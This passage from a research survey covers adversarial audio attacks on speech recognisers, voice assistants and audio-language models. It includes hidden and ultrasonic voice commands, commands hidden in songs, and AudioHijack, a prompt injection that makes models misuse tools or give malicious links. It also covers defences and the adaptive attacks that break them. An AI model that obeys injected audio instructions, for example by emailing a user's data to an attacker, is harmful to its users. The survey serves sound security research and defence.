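The researchers trained the sounds with simulated echo, background noise, random delays and the limits of ordinary loudspeakers so that the attack would work in a real room. They also made each sound resemble a phone notification or a car horn. In tests in an office, a flat and a car, the planted phrase appeared in 91.5% of recordings on average, and replacement worked in 89.5%. These tests covered only three models, and in the two indoor settings the attacker's loudspeaker was 10 to 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop. In a moving car, success fell to between 73% and 83%. The attack also worked on five people talking freely, though only with Whisper base as the target.

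Twenty listeners, who did not know about the attack, rated how natural the sounds seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Real environmental sounds averaged 4.1 and the attack sounds between 2.4 and 2.9. Liu and colleagues argue that the attack sounds could still blend into everyday surroundings, but the ratings don't measure whether someone busy talking would pay attention to them.

Two demonstrations showed planted words affecting software that relies on a transcript. In one, a note-taking program recorded that next week's meeting was cancelled, although nobody in the meeting had said so. In the other, a voice assistant built on Whisper received a planted instruction to answer wrongly and named Albuquerque as the capital of the United States. Zoom's transcription service, running at the same time, wrote down only the user's real question. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the sound was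 inconspicuous to people. It is better evidence that the sound did not work on Zoom's recogniser, but a single exchange is weak evidence for either conclusion.

### Predicting the next words

The attack by Xie and colleagues uses a language model to guess the speaker's next words, so it can take advantage of the sentence being spoken, which a fixed sound can't do. However, its best result against wav2vec 2.0, a word error rate of 36%, comes from a test in which the noise started the moment the attacker stopped listening. A real attacker would always start later because computing the noise takes time.

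Xie and colleagues also tested delays of half a second and one second. Averaging their results over the four lengths of opening they tried gives these word error rates:

| Noise fitted to | No delay | Delay of 0.5 or 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one universal perturbation) | 13.8% | 13.1% |
| The sound so far | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| The sound so far and the predicted words | 27.9% | 18.1% |

With a realistic delay, the predicted words add only two or three percentage points. The universal perturbation, which needs no computation during the attack, comes within five points of the full system.

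Another result makes it doubtful that the benefit comes from prediction. The researchers built a version that received wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of the coming words in place of the language model's guess. Without a delay, this version always did worse (24% against 36% in the best case), though it should have done better. Xie and colleagues conclude that the guess doesn't have to match what the speaker says. Perhaps having some text during training helps the noise generator, even if the text is wrong.

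They also report that their attack beat a conventional one that had access to the complete recording. An attacker with more information should be able to do at least as well, so the conventional attack probably wasn't as strong as it could have been. They tested only on audio files, not on sound played through a loudspeaker in a room.

### From one recogniser to another

All these attackers computed their sounds on a model whose parameters they knew, and the segments that muted one version of Whisper did not work on other versions. Raina and colleagues tried the tiny model's segment on the base, small and medium models, and the medium model's segment on the tiny, base and small models. Neither segment muted any recordings in these tests.

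They explain this by how the decoder picks a token. It produces an internal vector, compares it with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the closest match. Similar-sounding tokens tend to have similar stored vectors. The nearest neighbours of "zoo" include "Z", "j" and "ch" in nearly every version of Whisper, because the word sounds the same whichever model transcribes it. The end-of-text token has no sound, so its neighbours are unrelated from one version to the next, for example "Male" and "Pro" in tiny but "Everyone" and "sound" in medium. A segment that imitates the token for one model would therefore not imitate it for another.

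This explanation is only partly convincing. To test it, the researchers measured how far the token's position shifts between two models and compared that with the usual shift for real words. By this measure, the English-only tiny and base models should be unlikely to share a segment, as should tiny and medium. But when the researchers trained on several models at once, they found segments that muted both models in each of these pairs at least 95% of the time. When they trained on more than two models, no segment muted all of them. Shared muting segments therefore exist for some pairs, but a search on a single model doesn't find them.

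In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues found that even ordinary attacks, which involve no special tokens, rarely transferred between recognisers. Targeted attacks are especially unlikely to transfer because the second model must also output every token of the chosen sentence correctly. The recent evidence of transfer comes mostly from untargeted attacks.

Xie and colleagues found that adversarial noise transferred to some extent between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, another open recogniser. Both take in the raw sound wave, learned from large amounts of speech without transcripts, and read out each frame separately. Noise built for wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from 2% to as much as 19%, about half its effect on the original target. Noise built for HuBERT raised wav2vec 2.0's rate to at most 12%. On Whisper small, the noise changed the error rate by no more than about 1.5 percentage points.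 Whisper works from frequency features instead of the raw wave, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to make up for a damaged sound. Either difference might explain the smaller effect.

Computing a perturbation on several models at once can improve transfer, but it takes a lot of computation. Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Time Shuffle*, improved transfer using a single model. They first cut each speech sound into three pieces and shuffled them, which made the recordings unintelligible to people. Two of the three recognisers they tested still got roughly four words in five right. The recognisers evidently relied on very short stretches of sound, and the team reasoned that a perturbation aimed at these would depend less on the details of one model. Their search therefore uses gradients from shuffled copies of the recording as well as from the original.

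A perturbation computed this way on wav2vec raised the word error rate of two other recognisers from 2–3% to 25% and 26%, compared with 12% and 16% for a standard gradient attack. The rate on wav2vec itself was much higher, at 170%. Deng and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, and all three recognisers were trained on the same audiobooks, which may have made transfer easier. None of them was Whisper or a commercial service.

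Attackers can also query the target model directly instead of using a substitute. In *Decoding Deception*, Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah (2025) did this to Whisper using only its transcripts, and reached a word error rate of 50%. The noise they added had between 63% and 84% of the speech's amplitude, so any listener would notice it. Olivier and Raj had raised the word error rate of the smallest Whisper models to about 90% with white noise that was only slightly stronger, so the search may have been little more effective than adding random noise.

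The successes with faint or very short sounds therefore hold for open models whose parameters the attacker has. Liu and colleagues leave tests on closed commercial services to future work. But for many products, an attack doesn't need to transfer from one model to another. The voice assistant and note-taking program in Liu and colleagues' demonstrations both ran Whisper, whose parameters anyone can download. An operator might gain some protection by further training its copy on its own recordings. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Raina and colleagues tested this, since they attacked the models as released.

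## Voice assistants and commands hidden in sound

A voice assistant acts on what it transcribes, so an attack on one can do more than produce a wrong caption. By 2017, Siri, Google Now and Amazon's Alexa could place calls, send messages and open web pages. These assistants listen for a wake phrase such as "Hey Siri", pass the words that follow to a speech recogniser, usually on the company's servers, and carry out the command. Anyone who can make a sound near the device can try to give it commands. An owner would probably notice a stranger's voice telling her phone to make a call, so researchers looked for commands that a device obeys but people don't understand or don't hear.

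### Commands that sound like noise

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) exploited the fact that a speech recogniser keeps only a summary of the frequencies in each frame, while people use much more of the sound. They computed this summary for a spoken command and then turned it back into sound, which removed a lot of what listeners rely on. They didn't know the internal workings of Google's recogniser, so they adjusted the process by trial and error until they had a version that the recogniser accepted and that they thought people wouldn't understand. People hear garbled noise rather than a harmless message, so the result isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

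The researchers played the commands from loudspeakers about three metres from a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both using Google's recogniser, with background noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. They also paid people online to transcribe the commands, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcript had the right meaning:

| Command | Phones, normal version | Phones, garbled version | People, normal version | People, garbled version |
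|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Each figure for the phones comes from only 40 trials. "OK Google" worked as intended, but people understood the garbled "Call 911" better than the normal version. The researchers had thought the garbled version was unintelligible, and suggest that Americans may easily recognise such a familiar phrase. When the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away, the phones didn't detect any speech.

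Carlini and colleagues hid commands much better when they knew everything about the recogniser. They tested this on CMU Sphinx, an open-source program built on older statistical methods instead of a neural network. They made each speech sound far shorter than a person would, because a sound's length has little effect on whether Sphinx recognises it but matters to human listeners. Only one of 377 attempts by listeners to transcribe these commands captured the meaning. When the researchers put a hidden command between two spoken sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. Sphinx recognised a command played from half a metre away in 82 of 100 attempts.

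The team also looked at defences. A phone can beep or flash when it accepts a command, but people get used to these signals and ignore them. It can ask for a spoken confirmation, but if the answer is always the same, an attacker can hide that answer in sound too. A spoken puzzle that only people can solve would be safer, but Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of the puzzles from one supplier and more than two thirds of those from another. Randomly discarding 8% of the sound measurements reduced the share of garbled commands that Google transcribed correctly from 42% to 27%, and lowered accuracy on normal speech by about one percentage point.

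A classifier trained to spot garbled commands did best, catching 99.8% of them and wrongly rejecting 0.2% of normal ones. But it caught only 69% of the commands built for Sphinx, which it had not seen in training. The researchers concede that an attacker might design commands to get past it.

### Ultrasound and the microphone

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made commands that nobody could hear, by sending them as ultrasound. People can't hear frequencies above about 20,000 cycles per second, and phones filter these out before they digitise a sound. But the microphone and its amplifier come before the filter, and they distort the sound slightly. An ideal microphone would produce a signal proportional to the incoming sound s. A real one also adds a little of its square:

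output = A × s + B × s²

The attacker plays an ultrasonic tone whose strength follows the speech signal m, so that s = (1 + m) × tone. Squaring a tone gives a constant plus a tone of twice the frequency. Once the filter has removed everything above the audible range, this is left:

(B / 2) × (1 + m)² = (B / 2) × (1 + 2m + m²)

The term 2m is the spoken command, now at audible frequencies, and m² adds some distortion. The filter removes the ultrasound only after the microphone has made an audible copy.

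In an ultrasonic attack, the recogniser correctly transcribes a slightly distorted recording of a command, so training it better wouldn't stop the attack, but a microphone that ignores ultrasound would. The commands in *Hidden Voice Commands* exploit the recogniser itself, which transcribes words from an accurately recorded sound that most people don't take for speech.

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 types of device with seven recognisers, in an office with laboratory equipment. They counted a command as successful only if the device got every word right. These are some of the greatest distances at which the attack worked:

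| Device | Command, with the assistant already awake | Wake phrase |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 175 cm | 110 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 111 cm | 164 cm |
| Nexus 7 tablet | 88 cm | 87 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 36 cm | 56 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 18 cm | 12 cm |
| Audi Q3 | 10 cm | not tested |
| iPhone 6 Plus | failed | 2 cm |

All the iPhones ran Siri, so the large differences between them must come mostly from their microphones and circuits. Two phones of the same model gave similar results. The recogniser also made some difference. On one iPhone SE, Siri accepted commands from 30 centimetres away, but voice search in the Chrome browser accepted them only from 16 centimetres.

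Background noise interfered more with long commands than with short ones. An Apple Watch accepted the wake phrase in at least 90% of attempts, even at street noise levels. It accepted "Turn on airplane mode" every time at office noise levels, but only 80% of the time at café levels and 30% at street levels. A portable version of the attack, which used a smartphone instead of laboratory equipment, worked from 2 centimetres away, or from 27 centimetres with a small amplifier.

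Other researchers soon extended the range. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), Song and Mittal reported that ultrasonic commands worked every time on an Android phone three metres away, and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo two metres away. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes a later attack that used an array of ultrasonic loudspeakers to reach Alexa and Google Now from up to 7.6 metres. Turning up the volume extends the range only so far, because loudspeakers and air also distort strong signals, which can make the ultrasound audible. The survey lists this as an open problem for attackers.

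The iPhone 6 Plus resisted the attack well, which suggests that manufacturers could fix the fault in hardware. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell commands recovered from ultrasound apart from ordinary recordings. It classified all 14 test clips correctly, but 14 clips of one phrase are far too few to show how often it would reject a real owner's commands.

### Checking who is speaking

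Some assistants also check whether the voice belongs to their owner, which is called speaker verification. It is separate from recognition, which identifies the words spoken. The verifier compares the voice with recordings the owner made earlier and accepts or rejects it. A stricter verifier accepts fewer strangers who sound like the owner, but it also rejects the owner more often.

In 2017, Siri checked the speaker's voice only during the wake phrase, and accepted commands in any voice after that. The Echo accepted its wake word from anybody. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried to wake it with 89 others. It accepted 35 of them (39%), though the rate may differ when the owner is a real person. Once awake, Siri recognised a spoken command in all 89 voices. The researchers also assembled the wake phrase from pieces of other words in the owner's voice, and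 both versions they tried woke an iPhone 4S.

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues doubted that speaker verification was a practical answer to hidden commands. They argued that owners would switch it off if it rejected them too often, that everyone in a household would have to train a shared device, and that an attacker might imitate the owner's voice. Verification can still make an attack on the recogniser harder. Dar and colleagues found that a perturbation that makes a recogniser transcribe a long phrase can also keep software from matching the voice to its speaker. An attacker who needs both a particular transcript and a particular speaker therefore has to get the right output from two systems with one perturbation.

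### From a sound file to a room

A command sent by ultrasound arrives as something close to ordinary speech, and recognisers are built to cope with speech in ordinary rooms. A perturbation found with gradients is much more fragile, because it depends on small details of the signal. When an attacker submits a file, the model receives those details exactly as she computed them. When she plays the file aloud, the microphone picks up something else:

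recorded(t) = the sum, over all delays k, of h(k) × played(t − k), plus noise(t)

Here h(k) is the strength of the copy of the sound that arrives after a delay of k. Engineers call the set of these values the room impulse response. The direct sound arrives first, followed by reflections from the walls, the table and the ceiling. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, which is the interval at which many recognisers start a new frame. The echo of one frame therefore overlaps the next frame. The pattern of echoes changes when somebody moves the phone or opens a door.

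The loudspeaker and the microphone change the sound as well. A loudspeaker's membrane has mass and can't follow a very sudden jump in the signal, and every microphone favours some frequencies over others. The assistant also divides the recording into frames from its own starting point, so the boundaries may fall in different places than they did on the attacker's computer. If the user is talking too, the attacker doesn't know which words will overlap with the attack sound.

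Carlini and colleagues found that Sphinx transcribed their files correctly but failed when they played the same files through a loudspeaker. They changed the search that generated the audio to avoid jumps that the loudspeaker's membrane couldn't follow, and modeled what playback did to the sound. These changes weren't enough, even though the most important frequency features before and after playback had a correlation of 0.97. They finally succeeded by playing and recording the sound during the search itself and correcting for the measured error each time. One command took 32 hours to compute. The researchers worked in a quiet room with little echo, and expected the finished file to keep working on that particular loudspeaker.

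A faster method is to simulate rooms and devices during the search, as Liu and colleagues did for *GhostPrefix*, though this usually makes the sound easier to hear.

### Commands in songs

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in music, which people already play aloud and which can reach many listeners through radio or video sites. They used gradients to alter songs so that Kaldi, the research toolkit Schönherr and colleagues also attacked, would transcribe a chosen command. They made more than 200 altered songs from 26 originals and 12 commands. When given the audio files directly, Kaldi transcribed every word of every command correctly.

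The perturbations had 12% to 20% of the song's amplitude. The paper gives the change as less than 4% and concludes that it should be too slight to notice, but that figure refers to power, not amplitude. In a survey of 204 people, 15% to 28% of listeners, depending on the type of music, said something about these songs was abnormal, but nobody could make out a word of the hidden commands.

To make the songs more robust to playback through air, Yuan and colleagues added random noise during the search. They played two commands from three loudspeakers, each 1.5 metres from an iPhone 6S, and passed the phone's recordings to Kaldi. Success rates ranged from 60% to 96%, with the best results from a portable loudspeaker. The paper defines success rate as the share of words, rather than complete commands, that Kaldi gets right. If it used the same measure here, Kaldi got four words in ten wrong at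 the 60% rate, and an assistant would probably not have carried out the command.

These songs were also much more heavily altered, with perturbations at more than 80% of the music's amplitude. On average, 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal. Most of them didn't suspect the song, and 40% of all listeners thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or sounded like a radio. That may be enough for an attacker, because people put up with a bad loudspeaker and, again, nobody understood the hidden words.

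The iPhone served only as a microphone in this test. Yuan and colleagues didn't know of any commercial assistant that ran Kaldi, although Schönherr and colleagues concluded in the same year that the Amazon Echo did. Yuan and colleagues came closest to a commercial product with iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech company whose recogniser they could not inspect. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time on both its transcription service and its voice keyboard. "Airplane mode on" worked 66% of the time on the transcription service and never on the keyboard. "Open the door" also worked when the song came from a YouTube video half a metre away, or from a radio. The keyboard only turns speech into text and does not carry out commands. None of the songs the researchers tried worked on DeepSpeech until they had altered them again with Carlini and Wagner's method.

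Results from three short commands on one commercial recogniser are weak evidence that an attack would work on Siri or Alexa, especially since Abdullah and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between recognisers. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* describes earlier hidden commands as often tied to one model's parameters and to particular microphones and loudspeakers. DolphinAttack avoided this problem because it didn't depend on the recogniser's errors, and it is the one that worked on Siri, Alexa and Google Now.

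### Recordings that hijack an audio-language model

Some newer assistants work without a transcript. They use an audio-language model, which is a large language model that takes in sound directly, together with any text, and answers in text or speech. A user can give it a recording and ask for a summary, or ask what song is playing. Some of these models can also use tools, for example to search the web, download a file or send an email. An attacker then aims to change what the model does as well as what it writes.

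Chen, Wang and colleagues tested an attack they call AudioHijack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The attacker is a third party who alters audio, such as a podcast, a song or her own voice in an online meeting, before it reaches the user's assistant. She knows the model's parameters but can't see or change what the user asks the assistant to do with the audio. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instruction arrives in material that the model was only supposed to analyse.

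The team attacked 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, trying to cause six kinds of misbehaviour: claiming not to hear the recording, refusing a harmless request, stating something false, giving the user a malicious link, taking on a different persona, and using a tool without permission. For the five kinds that don't involve tools, the researchers made 13,000 attempts, all with user requests that they had not used to build the attack. Three commercial language models judged whether the misbehaviour had occurred. The average success rate across the 13 models was between 84% and 94% for each of the five kinds.

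Only three of the models could use tools. For these, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model made a valid tool call with the right details and the call ran. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across tasks, which is also the range the paper gives for the attack as a whole. The hardest task was to make the model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on one model and 83% on another, but only 59% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini, which often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email.

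SpeechGPT was the other exception, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. It turns sound into tokens from a vocabulary of only 1,000, whereas two other models of this type have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think this leaves an attacker with fewer ways to adjust the input. A small vocabulary probably also loses detail in ordinary recordings, which would be a serious drawback if it were used as a defence.

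The attack worked less often on longer recordings. In 97% of attempts, altering 15 seconds of a one-minute recording made the smallest model reply that it could not hear the audio. For a ten-minute recording, the rate fell to 58%, but altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%.

The title calls the attack imperceptible, but the paper reports no listening test. The researchers shaped the perturbation to resemble room echo, which ruins other attacks but helps disguise this one. Using standard formulas, they measured the distortion at only 3% to 4% of the recording's amplitude. However, they compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had echo added, so the measurement leaves out the echo. A listener might well hear that echo, and although she would have little reason to find it suspicious, the attack would then not be imperceptible.

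The team also tried the attack on three commercial models, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral, through the interfaces that these companies sell to developers. They used recordings that had already worked on open models on their own computers:

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
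| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers selected 50 successful recordings for each misbehaviour, so these figures measure how often a working attack transfers to another model, not how often a new attack would work. The attackers had open versions of the first two models. Voxtral Small is a harder case because its language model is different and much larger, with 24 billion parameters. However, it uses the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini, which probably explains why so many attacks still worked. The malicious link, which has to be correct to the last character, transferred worst.

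### How little the defences helped

Chen and colleagues tested five defences, most of them adapted from work on prompt injection in text. The simplest was to warn the model about hidden instructions and show it an example. For four of the six misbehaviours, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than seven percentage points. The researchers reused recordings built for the undefended model, so the attack was not designed to overcome the warning.

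They then had the model compare its own answer with the user's request and report any mismatch. This check caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers. It did better on openly malicious behaviour, but missed nearly all the cases where the model refused a request or claimed not to hear the audio. An answer such as "I can't help with that" looks normal, and nothing in the text shows that a recording caused it.

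Two other defences looked for altered recordings by changing the sound and checking how much the model's output probabilities moved. One hid some of the audio tokens. Given one altered and one harmless recording, the detector would correctly pick the altered one 71% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the threshold was set so that it missed altered recordings at the same rate as it flagged harmless ones, that rate was between 21% and 36%, which is too high for a service to use.

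The other was WaveGuard, which distorts the sound, for example by filtering or resampling it. On the same measure it scored below 60%, little better than guessing. The test departed from WaveGuard's original design, which compares two transcripts. An audio-language model doesn't produce a transcript, so the researchers had to compare output probabilities instead.

The most successful defence examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word. Hijacked models gave unusually high weight to the recording and little to the user's request. A simple classifier trained on this difference caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of the inputs it flagged were attacks. The 98% figure would be much lower in real traffic, where altered recordings are rare.

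The researchers also tested this last defence against an adaptive attack, whose perturbation pulled less attention towards the recording. The classifier caught only 69% of these attacks, and the change lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten percentage points.

None of the five defences limits what a hijacked model can do. Voxtral Mini's tendency to ask before sending an email did so at least some of the time, though it was not added to stop this attack. Carlini and colleagues had warned that an attacker can fake a spoken confirmation. Confirmation by a button on a screen would be harder to fake with sound, but it would make a voice assistant somewhat less convenient.

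Microsoft also pointed to the software around the model in its reply to the study, which the news site Futurism reported. The company described the tests as "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It said that in practice models are often part of larger applications, and that it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protection. The researchers did test models with a few simple tools rather than finished products. But Microsoft's reply leaves the protection to each developer and doesn't mention any change to the model. Mistral did not answer a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

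Futurism's article opens with a hypothetical scenario in which criminals hide such a signal in a YouTube video and use a smart speaker to get at private photos and bank accounts. It doesn't cite a real case. Chen and colleagues gave their recordings to the models as files, so it isn't known whether the attack would work if the recordings were played through a loudspeaker. An assistant that downloads a podcast and processes the file is a more realistic target, because the perturbation arrives intact.

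The attacker also needs the weights of the target model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues did not attack closed systems such as ChatGPT's voice mode or Gemini Live, and they say attacks still don't transfer well enough between model families. Assistants built on open models, such as products that run Whisper, lack this protection. According to the lead author, computing a working signal takes about half an hour.

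## Cleaning or checking audio before recognition

Slight noise destroyed the phrases planted by the 2018 attack on DeepSpeech without affecting ordinary transcripts. WaveGuard and similar defences exploit this weakness by altering every recording a little before transcribing it. An operator can use the transcript of the altered recording, or compare it with the transcript of the original and treat a large difference as a sign of an attack. Researchers built WaveGuard to protect speech recognisers, and it did little to stop AudioHijack.

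### Compression, rounding and smoothing

MP3 compression was an early proposed defense. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), a paper on audio puzzles meant to stop automated programs, reports that several studies suggested it because the encoder discards inaudible sounds and should remove a faint perturbation along with them.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tried simpler alterations. They rounded each sound measurement to a multiple of a fixed step, replaced it with the median of its neighbours, or halved the number of measurements per second (the sampling rate) and then filled in the missing ones. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, without adapting it to the defence, using 50 clips from audiobooks and 50 from Common Voice. The alterations removed 60% to 72% of the transcription errors on attacked audiobooks, but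 only about a quarter on Common Voice. On clean audiobooks, taking the median increased errors by about 18%, and halving the sampling rate almost quadrupled them. Taking the median added no errors on clean Common Voice clips. A neural network that compressed and rebuilt the sound did worst, raising the word error rate on clean Common Voice clips from 27.5% to 57.6%.

Yang and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks that included the alteration in their search. Rounding hinders gradient methods because a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so they allowed only changes that were whole multiples of the rounding step, which rounding preserves. The adaptive attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time.

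However, the attacks needed louder noise. Its peak rose from 1.6% of the speech's peak to between 5% and 9% for most of the alterations, and to about 30% for rounding. Yang and colleagues describe the increase as tolerable to the ear, but anyone would notice noise at 30%. By their figures, rounding had stopped the quiet attacks, though a better attack later beat even coarser rounding with noise at 1.5%.

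The first set of results looked good because the original search only had to fool the undefended recogniser. The search did not favour perturbations that would survive rounding, so almost any disturbance could break the ones it found. Such a test measures how fragile one set of perturbations is, but gives little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the NIST-cited exercise against 13 published defences, states that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard" and recommends such tests only as a sanity check.

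### Part of a clip against the whole

Yang and colleagues had more confidence in a check based on how speech unfolds over time. The operator transcribes the whole clip, then transcribes the first half alone and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. Ordinary speech passes easily. In one of their examples, the first half of a sentence about rats came out the same except that "rats" became "raps". When they altered a clip so that it would be transcribed as "this is an adversarial example", its first half came out as "thes on adequate". The attack had fitted the perturbation to the whole recording, so the first half alone didn't produce the beginning of the phrase.

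Given one attacked clip and one ordinary clip, the check would pick out the attacked one about 93% of the time. It also caught every *CommanderSong* sample tested. The recogniser still transcribes the original recording, so the check adds no errors to transcripts of clean speech, but it can raise false alarms.

Yang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the check. Altering only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time, and attacking the two halves separately and joining them failed. A third attack tried to make the recogniser transcribe the whole clip as the target phrase and the first half as the start of that phrase. This lowered detection to between 52% and 64%, depending on how they compared the transcripts (guessing would score 50%). When the defender cut the clip at a random point, detection recovered to between 78% and 89% on the two error-rate measures. They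 concluded that the check could resist adaptive attacks.

The 2020 exercise broke this defence, the only one it included from outside image classification. The researchers became suspicious because Yang and colleagues' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. An attacker who can add unlimited noise should always succeed, if only by drowning out the speech, so a failure points to a fault in the attack. They wrote their own version of the third attack and made it succeed at three cutting points at once, a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through, which in their tests also covered the points in between. The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the check every time. The median peak of the noise rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 values.

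### Comparing transcripts before and after

*WaveGuard* describes a check that keeps the whole clip and alters the sound instead. The operator transcribes the recording, alters it, transcribes it again and measures the distance between the two transcripts:

distance = character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other / length of the longer transcript

If the distance exceeds a threshold, the operator treats the recording as an attack.

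Suppose a system has a threshold of 30%. Someone says "turn on the lamp", and the recogniser transcribes it correctly. After the alteration, it returns "turn on the lamb". One edit over 16 characters gives a distance of about 6%, so the system accepts the command. Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation to the same recording so that the recogniser returns "open the door". The alteration destroys the perturbation, and the second transcript is "turn on the lamp". The two transcripts are ten edits apart, a distance of 63%, so the system rejects the recording.

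An attacker who knows about the check will look for a perturbation that makes the recognizer output "open the door" both times. The distance between the two transcripts is then zero, which is lower than the distance for the unaltered recording.

WaveGuard tested five alterations on 100 Common Voice clips and attacked versions of them. Three resembled those of Yang and colleagues: rounding, a lower sampling rate, and a filter that weakens very high and very low frequencies. The other two rebuilt the sound from a summary. One reduced it to the 80 mel bands that many recognisers use, then reconstructed a recording by estimating the fine timing that the bands leave out. The other, linear predictive coding, described the speech by the changing shape of the speaker's vocal tract and made new sound from that description.

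When attackers ignored the defence, all five classified at least 98.5% of clips correctly for Carlini and Wagner's attack and at least 99% for Qin and colleagues' masked attack. A universal perturbation was harder to detect (83% to 92%) because it only garbles the original words, so the two transcripts differ less. The researchers also report catching nearly all the targeted attacks with no false alarms in 100 clips. But the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, which would be a nuisance in a voice assistant that somebody uses all day.

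The check takes a second transcription, which can run alongside the first, plus less than a second for the alteration on an ordinary processor.

For the adaptive test, the attacker knew everything and minimised

size(δ) + error(x + δ, target) + error(altered version of x + δ, target)

For rounding and filtering, the attack used the real alteration to check each transcript but ignored it when computing the gradient. The other three needed a more exact calculation. Half the test clips were attacks, so an accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing:

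| Alteration | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker informed | Peak of the informed attacker's noise, relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Vocal-tract coding | 100% | 86% | 3.4% |
| Vocal-tract coding, louder attack | | 72.5% | 6.7% |
| Vocal-tract coding, loudest attack | | 50% | 15% |
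| Rebuilding from mel bands | 100% | 95.5% | 3.4% |
| Rebuilding from mel bands, louder attack | | 84% | 6.7% |
| Rebuilding from mel bands, loudest attack | | 50% | 18% |

An attack on the undefended recogniser needed noise at 0.5%, so filtering added almost no protection. The two methods that rebuild the sound protected it much better, because a perturbation must change the summary itself to survive them, and that seems to require audible noise. The defence's designers obtained these figures from one attack on DeepSpeech, and the experience with the half-clip check is a reason to treat them as an upper limit on the protection.

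### Adding noise and taking a vote

In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) try to recover the right words rather than only detect an attack. Their method comes from image classification, where the system adds random noise to the input, classifies it, repeats this with fresh noise and returns the most common answer. If the random noise is much stronger than the perturbation, the model can barely distinguish noisy copies of an attacked input from noisy copies of the original.

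Voting on whole transcripts is a problem for speech because a hundred noisy copies of one recording typically gave a hundred different transcripts. Olivier and Raj instead lined up the transcripts and chose the most common word at each position, using a tool that NIST introduced in 1997 for combining transcripts from different recognisers. Sixteen copies were enough for this method. The two researchers also either retrained the recogniser briefly on noisy speech or ran a noise-reduction filter before transcribing.

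They tested this on DeepSpeech2, a successor to DeepSpeech, with 100 audiobook clips. The attacker knew the defence and averaged the gradient over 16 random draws at each step. With no limit on loudness, the attack eventually got close to its target phrase every time, so the useful measure is how much noise it needed:

| Defence | Word error rate, clean speech | Attacker's noise, relative to the speech's amplitude |
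|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4% |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16% |
| Light noise and voting, retrained | 11% | 20% |
| Light noise and voting, not retrained | 17% | 32% |
| Heavier noise and voting, retrained | 14% | 40% |
| Heavier noise and voting, not retrained | 31% | 56% |

These percentages compare average strength, not peaks, so they aren't directly comparable with WaveGuard's figures. Heavier noise with retraining forced the attack to be about nine times as loud, but added six errors per hundred words. MP3 compression did surprisingly well, achieving most of what light smoothing did with almost no added errors, though it was less effective against attacks that only garble the transcript.

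### What the guarantee covers

Smoothing also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which none of the earlier defences had. Let f be the recogniser with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its input, and let s be some sentence. Suppose that, with probability p above one half, the transcript of a recording x differs from s by a word error rate below k. Olivier and Raj prove that for any perturbation δ smaller than R,

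probability that WER(f(x + δ), s) < k is still above 1/2, where R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of δ here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, which is 1.28 when p is 90%.

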